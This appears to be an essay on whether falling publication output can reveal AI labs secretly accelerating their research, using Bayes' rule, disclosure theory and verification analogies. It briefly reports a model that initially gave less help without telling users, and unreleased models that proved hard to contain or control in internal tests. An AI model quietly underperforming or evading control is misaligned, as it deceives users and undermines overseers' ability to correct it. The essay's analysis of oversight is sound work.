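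In the "outputs" section of its November post, OpenAI measures its research by lines of code changed, experiments, and a capabilities index, not by papers. This is reasonable for a company that mainly wants better models, but it means a paper count tracks something OpenAI may not treat as a measure of progress.

### Did public discoveries speed up?

If AI was making research faster, published discoveries should have come faster too. In August METR looked for changes in trend in public records of discovery from January 2026, when an effect of AI might start to show. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR's staff audited the results. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports a sharp acceleration in finding software security flaws, a likely one in mathematics, and no clear change in how quickly algorithms became more efficient.

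Researchers disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of the 39. The number of known vulnerabilities grew much faster than the number that attackers had exploited. This might mean that many of the new finds were less important, or just that attackers take time to exploit them.

In mathematics, monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. Submissions are a poor measure of discovery, so METR also looked at well-known lists of open problems. AI solved three of the listed problems in 2026, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration. Those tallies leave out the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, which make the case for acceleration much stronger.

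The seven efficiency series matter most for AI research, and none showed a clear acceleration. In the nanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. AI was credited in only five of the improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the total gain. AI set the latest acknowledged record in a similar contest for image recognition, cutting the time by about 23%, but earlier entrants had made equally large improvements.

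One possible explanation, according to METR, is that labs may be finding ways to make AI more efficient without disclosing them. Labs do sometimes announce the size of a gain, as when OpenAI reported that work by one of its models had made another step of its process over 15% more efficient. Labs can also make it harder for outsiders to find such improvements. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes measures that make the model less helpful with developing frontier language models, such as with building training systems. At first, the model did not tell users when it was giving less help.

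But secrecy can't easily explain all seven series. Two of them track the chess engine Stockfish and a public library of hard optimisation problems. Neither sped up, although AI labs have little reason to hide improvements in these areas. People may have spent far less on AI for these problems than on AI for finding security flaws, or AI may have been worse at them. So the flat record in public AI algorithms is compatible with hidden progress at the labs, but not much evidence for it.

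### Stronger models behind closed doors

On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. The models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and some sources wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

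Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

If the companies did stop releasing their best models, they would probably publish less, and they could openly give safety as the reason. They would have no public launches to issue system cards for, and might keep related research private to prevent misuse. Their researchers could still use the models, so research might accelerate at the same time. Even if a lab's safety explanation was sincere, outsiders could not tell from the drop in output how fast its research was moving.

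Unreleased models also make it harder to judge a lab's progress from its public models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

Yet these models were hardly a secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had already used unreleased models to produce famous proofs, and employees were willing to talk to a reporter. In this case, results and leaks revealed the gap between internal and public models, so no one needed publication counts to detect it.

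### Would a lab that hid its acceleration behave the same way?

Some effects of automation, such as easier drafting and less time for researchers to write, don't depend on secrecy. A lab that was hiding an acceleration would probably experience them too. A full count of Anthropic's and OpenAI's output in 2026 could help to measure these effects.

Unlike a lab trying to conceal faster research, OpenAI and Anthropic have reasons to publish evidence of it. OpenAI argues that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and it wants to encourage others to disclose more. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a coordinated slowdown, and the company presents its measurements as information for that debate.

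This creates a selection problem. Suppose ten labs speed up their research. Seven announce it and keep publishing as before, while three hide it and publish half as much. Anyone who studied only the seven would conclude that acceleration does not reduce output, and would miss the drop at the three secretive labs, which are the ones we want to detect.

An open lab can also withhold relevant information. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version contained more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling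 of progress that is plausibly due to AI.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR read the private version of the risk report, which is how METR found that it differed from the public one. A count of publications would include the August report but would not show this difference.

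## How far should a fall in output change an observer's mind?

A fall in output should usually change an observer's mind only slightly, because output often falls at labs that are not secretly speeding up. The size of the change should depend on how much more often output would fall at a lab that was. Anthropic and OpenAI have already reported faster research, so for them hidden acceleration has to mean research moving much faster than they have said.

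### Putting a number on suspicion

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or one chance that a hypothesis is true for every nine that it is false. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

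Here is an example with invented numbers. Before looking at a lab's publications, an observer puts the probability that it is hiding an acceleration at 10%. The observer thinks output would fall with probability 0.6 if the lab were hiding one and 0.4 if it weren't. If output then falls, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the odds go from 1:9 to 1.5:9, and the probability rises to about 14%.

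If output at an ordinary lab would instead fall with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 6, the odds become 6:9, and the probability rises to 40%. The lab's actions and the observer's opinion of how secretive labs behave are the same in both cases. The results differ only because of the assumption about how often output falls at labs that aren't hiding an acceleration.

An observer can sometimes better estimate how likely a lab's output was to fall without a hidden acceleration by finding out what else changed there. Suppose that half of ordinary labs reorganise or tighten their publication rules in a given year, and that output falls at 70% of those labs but at only 10% of the rest, or 40% overall. Someone who can establish that a particular lab did neither should use 10% instead of 40%. This assumes that a lab hiding an acceleration is just as likely to have done neither, and that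 its output would still fall with 60% probability. An observer could therefore learn more from a few conversations with employees than from another year of counting papers.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because an outsider sees only a noisy count. Suppose the observer's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall. In the more favourable case, the test would then raise an alarm with probability 0.5 at a lab hiding an acceleration and 0.125 at an ordinary one. The likelihood ratio drops from 6 to 4, and an alarm raises the probability of a hidden acceleration to 31% instead of 40%.

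### What does steady output imply?

If a fall in output is evidence for hidden acceleration, steady output must be evidence against it. In the first example, output stays steady with probability 0.4 at a lab hiding an acceleration and 0.6 at an ordinary lab. The likelihood ratio is two thirds, so the probability of hidden acceleration drops from 10% to about 7%.

| Probability before looking | After a fall (0.6 against 0.4) | After steady output | After a fall (0.6 against 0.1) | After steady output |
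|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 14% | 7% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 86% | 31% |

Steady output is only mildly reassuring because a lab might keep publishing minor work as cover. But an observer can't count both a fall and steady output as evidence of secret acceleration. An observer who expects to become more suspicious after either result should be more suspicious already. In the first example, there is a 42% chance of a fall, which would raise the probability of secret acceleration to 14%, and a 58% chance of steady output, which would lower it to 7%. The weighted average is 10%, the observer's starting probability.

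A fall in output may not be a reason for more suspicion. AI makes papers easier to draft, so output might fall less often at labs that were secretly speeding up their research. If the probability of a fall were 0.3 at those labs and 0.4 at others, a fall would lower the observer's estimate that a lab was secretly speeding up from 10% to just under 8%.

If a lab has never published much, its continued silence is almost no evidence for or against a secret acceleration. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it leaves every prior belief unchanged, which happens when the signal is equally probable whatever the truth is. Anthropic's silence about capabilities research is close to neutral. Suppose a lab with a similar policy of silence publishes nothing on training methods in 98% of ordinary years and 99% of years in which it is hiding an acceleration. Another year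 without such a publication would raise an observer's probability of a hidden acceleration from 10% to 10.1%.

### Why silence can give away bad news

A lab knows that people may draw conclusions from what it leaves out, and it can consider this when deciding what to publish. Economists study such decisions in disclosure theory, mostly with companies and their shareholders in mind.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* uses students' grades to explain a result called unravelling. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and anyone can check a transcript that a student chooses to show. If only students with at least 3.8 show theirs, people will assume that a student who shows nothing has about a 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by showing their transcripts. Once they do, the average among the remaining students drops to 2.45, so everyone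 above 2.45 shows theirs too. This continues until people assume that a student who shows nothing has a 2.0.

Milgrom proved a more general version, in which a salesman knows several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but cannot lie. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Milgrom describes Sanford Grossman's version, also published in 1981, as using essentially the same argument.

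If labs only had to satisfy a regulator worried about runaway research, silence would be very informative. The slowest lab would open its records to prove that it was slow. The next slowest would follow so that nobody mistook it for a faster one, and eventually only the fastest lab would have a reason to stay quiet. But labs also have investors, who want research to be fast, so a slow lab may well keep its records closed and accept the regulator's suspicion rather than disappoint its investors.

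Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one presented. Readers of AI research are in much the same position, because a lab with more results than anyone can follow will promote its best ones. Readers can then infer little about the lab from the absence of a few ordinary papers.

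### When silence gives little away

The result fails if disclosure harms the person disclosing, as Robert Verrecchia showed in a 1983 paper summarised in Zhu's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015). Suppose that showing a transcript hurts a student as much as losing half a grade point. Only students with at least a 3.0 now show theirs. The silent students average 2.5, so for someone with exactly 3.0, the half-point gain from showing a transcript only offsets the harm. Silence still suggests below-average grades, but they could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0.

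It also fails if outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives this as one explanation for why managers keep quiet. Suppose half the students have no grades yet and can't prove it. Those with grades below about 2.83 can hide among them, and people will treat any silent student as a 2.83, which isn't much worse than the overall average of 3.0.

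It is unrealistic to assume that AI labs can disclose their research for free or that observers know everything there is to disclose. When a lab publishes a training method, it loses whatever advantage its rivals gain from reading the paper. Verrecchia's model assumes this cost is the same for all news, which Smith notes economists often criticise. For a lab, the cost probably rises with the value of the discovery. Suppose publishing any method earns a lab $5 million in prestige and recruitment but costs it half of what the method is worth. The lab will publish methods worth less than $10 million and keep the more valuable ones secret. This is the reverse of Verrecchia's model, in which the best news is always disclosed.

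This reversal supports watching publications, since silence from a lab known to have made discoveries would suggest that the discoveries were valuable. But outsiders usually don't know whether a lab has made any, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that secret internal models are harder to monitor than released ones. Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug companies because their research produces important results at times that outsiders can't predict. AI research does too, so a lab with a secret breakthrough can look like one that has found nothing.

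Only some claims are hard to verify. Anyone with a computer can check a proof written in Lean, but METR needed eleven weeks and access to internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defends the assumption that managers can make verifiable announcements by noting that they learn about their firms from budgets. A lab has similar records of how it divides its computing power, which an auditor could check but the public generally can't. Proving that it has nothing else to report is harder still for a lab. Milgrom acknowledges that the simple model assumes buyers can verify even that.

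### Good news that rivals could copy

The students and the salesman in these examples are hiding bad news, but a lab with a secret research acceleration would be hiding a success, which companies ordinarily want to announce.

Whether a firm announces good news depends heavily on how its competitors would react, according to Smith. If the news would lead rivals to produce less, both investors and competition give the firm a reason to announce it. Smith suggests that significant technological progress may be such news. If the news would show rivals an opportunity and lead them to produce more, the firm has a reason to keep quiet.

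Announcing an AI breakthrough can show that a lab is ahead, but publishing the method can help rivals catch up. A lab may therefore do best to announce the result and withhold the method, as OpenAI did with its Navier–Stokes proof. Any lab with a method worth copying has this incentive, so the theory predicts fewer papers on training methods whether or not research is accelerating.

Rivals' reactions also matter less if the rivals have already decided what to do. Smith describes a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton in which an established firm faces a single potential competitor. The firm reveals what it knows when the competitor is likely to enter the market anyway, but in some cases it stays quiet when its news could change the competitor's decision. If other labs are already racing as hard as they can, the leader has little reason to hide its lead from them.

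Silence is harder to interpret when a government has not yet decided whether to intervene. Smith describes another 1990 model, by Alfred Wagenhofer, in which another party is more likely to take an action that hurts the firm when the firm's news is very good. The firm may then disclose only moderately good news. By analogy, a lab that answers to both investors and a nervous government might announce that its research was going twice as fast, but say nothing if it were going ten times as fast or not speeding up at all. An outsider who heard nothing would then have to work out whether the lab was struggling or far ahead.

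### Five kinds of silence

Some falls in output are more suspicious than others. The probabilities below, like the earlier ones, are invented. They are rough judgments of what might happen at a lab in a given year, and the ranking of the rows by likelihood ratio is easier to defend than the values.

| What the observer sees | Probability if the lab is hiding an acceleration | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | A 10% suspicion becomes |
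|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general decline in output | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Named researchers stay but stop publishing | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 18% |
| A stop at one lab only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 18% |
| A stop in one topic | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 25% |
| A stop with no announced policy | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 31% |

A general decline is the weakest sign because it has many possible causes. The most likely one is that the lab has moved people to products. An observer can check whether former authors now appear in product announcements, and whether the lab's models are improving faster than its growing computing power would explain. Product work could explain the missing papers but not that extra improvement. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* mentions another possible clue, a lab running far more computing power than its customers could be using. According to the post, this would probably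 be very hard to establish, because an outsider would have to know how much computing each model needs and how heavily the public uses it.

Individual researchers often publish nothing for a year, so tracking named researchers is less precise than it sounds. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), which covers about 60,700 AI researchers, found that those in industry averaged 0.79 papers a year. If papers arrived at random at that rate, a researcher would publish nothing in 45% of years. Ten such researchers working independently would all publish nothing in the same year less than once in 2,000 years. But members of one team don't work independently, and a transfer to a product or a promotion into management could easily stop all ten from publishing.

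The best check is to find out what the researchers are doing instead. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist on the British bomb project, did this during the war. In a recollection on the American Institute of Physics website, he explains that a German physics journal listed every university's lectures each semester. The lists showed nearly all the German physicists teaching their usual subjects in their usual places. Similar lists for Britain or America would have looked very different. Peierls thought the lists were reliable because a false entry would have attracted attention locally. Flerov had taken German physicists' silence as a sign of a bomb project, but the lecture lists correctly suggested that there was no large one.

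A modern observer could look at conference attendance, teaching, peer review and job titles, but this would work much less well for a lab that had automated its research. Peierls could rely on the lists because a bomb project needed many physicists, whereas a small group directing AI systems could leave most of the lab's researchers in their normal jobs.

If output stops at one lab while others carry on, a database problem or a new arXiv rule is a less likely cause. The obvious alternative to hidden progress is trouble at that lab, such as Meta's repeated reorganisations or the security problems that disrupted OpenAI's research in the summer of 2026. A lab in trouble will tend to lose staff and release late or disappointing models. If its models improve for no visible reason, hidden progress becomes more likely. A lab could escape this test by deliberately releasing weaker models. A halt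 at one lab is also only modest evidence of hidden progress because tools that speed up research there would probably be available, in some form, to its closest rivals, which might then go quiet too.

A stop in one topic is more informative than a general fall in output if the topic is closely related to research acceleration. A lab that stops publishing on robotics may just have closed its robotics team, but it is more suspicious if a lab stops publishing only on how to train AI agents to do research. Even then, the lab may only be protecting a product, or it may have run out of ideas or dropped the subject.

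Patents can help to show whether the work is continuing. Analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, compare scientific papers and patents with what each country has declared (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014, *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities*). Companies often apply for a patent before publishing, so patents can be an early sign of what they are working on. If a lab's papers on a topic stop but its new patent applications don't, the lab probably hasn't abandoned the topic. However, patent offices usually keep applications confidential for 18 months, and a lab may prefer to keep a training method as a trade secret. Patents also wouldn't show how much of the work AI was doing. To distinguish acceleration from ordinary secrecy, an observer would need evidence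 of results, such as a sharp drop in the computing power that the lab's models need to reach a given level of performance.

The most suspicious pattern is when a lab stops publishing without announcing a policy, since the press soon reported new publication rules at Google and Meta. The lab may still have a rule that nobody has reported. Observers would eventually recognize an embargo, because the delayed papers would come out some months later describing old work.

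The observer can also ask the lab for an explanation. The unravelling argument works better here than for research findings, because an ordinary explanation such as a reorganisation is usually easy to give and the lab certainly knows whether it has one. A refusal to explain may therefore be more informative than the missing papers, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because the true reason might be embarrassing or involve a lawsuit. A lab could also give a false explanation. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a lab could delay a release by saying that its model was cheating on its tasks and needed more work.

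Several patterns together are stronger evidence than one, but multiplying their likelihood ratios would exaggerate their strength. Suppose one lab stops publishing on one topic, its specialists stay employed but go quiet, and the lab has announced no policy that explains the change. Multiplying ratios of 2, 3, 2 and 4 gives 48, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 84%. But moving a single team to a confidential product could cause all four patterns at once. If the whole combination had a 5% chance of appearing at a lab hiding an acceleration and a 0.5% chance at an ordinary lab, the ratio would be 10 and the suspicion would rise to 53%.

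### The best case for the signal

AI research leaves few other traces visible to outsiders. According to an analysis cited in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), researchers developed around half of the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Large-scale tests are easier to detect, but a frontier lab would run them in data centres that are already publicly known. Papers on training methods are one of the few places where outsiders could see this work directly, so it makes sense to notice when they disappear.

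The number of people to follow is also manageable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, and the group working on training methods at any one lab is much smaller. A specialist could read what that group publishes and notice which questions it no longer discusses, without needing the lab's permission.

A lab that knew about this kind of monitoring could keep a simple count of its output from falling, but it would have more trouble fooling specialists. To appear to publish normally on training methods, it would have to release methods good enough to convince them, which would help its rivals. It could publish old discoveries instead, but specialists might then notice that the papers no longer matched the quality of the lab's models.

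Finally, weak evidence can be useful if acting on it takes little effort. Scher makes this point about lie detectors, which are unreliable but might still show investigators where to look. Suppose an observer would question a lab if the probability of a hidden acceleration were above 12%. With even the weakest ratio in the table, a fall in output would raise the probability from 10% to 14%, so the observer would question the lab. Steady output would lower it to 7%. A government that required a probability of 50% before sending inspectors would not send them because of the same fall.

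### The best case against it

Nobody has measured how often output falls at labs that are hiding an acceleration, because there is no confirmed case of one. The 0.6 in the example and every other figure in that column are guesses. Labs have become more secretive for ordinary reasons in several documented cases. An observer who had raised the alarm over GPT-4 in 2023, Google's restrictions in 2023 and 2025, and Meta's new review process in 2025 would, as far as anyone knows, have been wrong all four times. This record doesn't prove that the next alarm would be false, because a successfully hidden acceleration wouldn't appear in it. But it suggests that the probability of a fall for ordinary reasons is closer to 0.4 than to 0.1.

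Specialists in verification also expect more from other methods. Scher lists 28 ways governments could check compliance with an international ban on some AI research or make violations less likely. For secret projects, he puts whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence gathering on known and unknown targets. He also mentions monitoring public research, and notes that the IAEA already collects scientific literature for its inspections. But he thinks this might work against rule-breakers who aren't hiding, such as researchers who publish forbidden work because they believe in it. That kind of monitoring looks for published papers, which are much easier to interpret as evidence than an absence of papers.

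An insider can provide far stronger evidence than a fall in output. If an employee comes forward with convincing internal documents, and this is 100 times more likely when the lab is hiding an acceleration than when it isn't, a 10% suspicion should rise to 92%. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC offers them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government with a limited budget would probably learn more from a scheme like this than from years of counting papers.

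The signal may also get weaker as hidden acceleration becomes more plausible. It works best while human researchers make most of the discoveries and want to publish them. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research within several years, and notes that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. If that happens, openly accelerating labs may also publish less, because their staff have less time to write. Falls in output would then become common at labs that aren't hiding anything, and the likelihood ratio would move towards 1.
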